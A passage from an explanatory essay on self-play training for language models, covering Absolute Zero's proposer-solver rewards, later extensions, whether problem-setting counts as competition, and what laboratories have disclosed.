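Each problem concerns a short program, its input and its output, and the solver has to supply whichever of the three is missing. For example, the program might square a number and add 1.

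| Type of problem | The solver sees | The solver must find |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input 3 | The output, 10 |
| Abduction | The program and the output 10 | An input that works, such as 3 |
| Induction | The pairs 1→2, 2→5 and 3→10 | A program that fits them |

A computer runs the code to check the answer, so nobody has to write problems or solutions. The process starts from one program that returns its input unchanged.

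The solver earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The proposer earns 1 − r, where r is the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds, but nothing if the solver never succeeds. Without this exception, the proposer would do best by setting impossible problems. If the solver makes eight attempts and has probability p of success in each, the proposer's average reward is

$$1 - p - (1-p)^8$$

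| Solver's chance of success per attempt | Proposer's average reward |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 26% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

The proposer earns the most reward for problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. As the solver learns to solve them, its success rate r rises and the proposer's reward falls, so training favours harder problems. This fits the definition of an autocurriculum, because each role's learning changes the other's task.

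Several later systems extend the method. R-Zero trains a challenger and a solver together, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the method to search agents, *LongZero* (2026) to reasoning over long texts, *Explorer-Zero* (2026) to tasks with many steps, and *G-Zero* (2026) to open-ended writing. The "zero" means that no training problems are made by humans. The models still start from pretraining on human text, so their results can't show that problem-setting would produce broad ability without that pretraining.

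Programs can express a far wider range of problems than the rules of Go, which partly answers Clune's objection to fixed games. The problems are still limited to those whose answers a computer can check, and it can't check whether an essay is good by running it. Li and colleagues note that some systems reward agreement among a model's own answers instead of checking them. That reward reinforces a mistake if, for example, six of eight answers contain it. Li and colleagues think games avoid this problem because the game program decides who won and the model can't manipulate the result.

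### Whether setting problems is competition

The rewards in Absolute Zero are partly competitive. When the solver succeeds at least once, its average reward is r and the proposer's is 1 − r, so whatever one gains the other loses. When the solver never succeeds, both get zero. The proposer's reward is therefore highest when the solver succeeds rarely but at least once, which makes this a mixed-motive game.

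It also lacks much of what makes an opponent demanding. The proposer sets a problem and then does nothing while the solver works on it, so the solver doesn't have to predict the proposer's next move. Neither role gains by bluffing or hiding its plans. The proposer is more like a teacher rewarded for setting hard but fair exams. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026) makes the rivalry more explicit by treating problem-setting as pursuit and evasion.

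Absolute Zero mostly qualifies as competition if that only means two learners have opposed rewards, but not in the sense Humphrey's argument requires, which is having to outthink an opponent that responds during play. A useful experiment would be to replace the trained proposer with a fixed program that picks problems of the same difficulty. If the solver improved just as much, the gain would come from well-chosen problems rather than from rivalry between the roles.

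### What laboratories have disclosed

Companies have publicly described some of their reinforcement learning. Besides AlphaProof, Silver and Sutton cite DeepSeek, which reported that its model developed problem-solving strategies when given "the right incentives" instead of explicit instruction. Neither example shows a leading model learning from an opponent.

Both accounts also predate the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't establish whether those models trained on games, played against copies of themselves or set their own problems. A company may have used these methods without saying so, since it has commercial reasons to keep successful ones secret. The published experiments with SPIRAL and GameSmith used much smaller open models, so they can't show what self-play contributes to the largest ones. Showing that would require a company to release results for the same model trained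 with and without self-play, using equal computing power.
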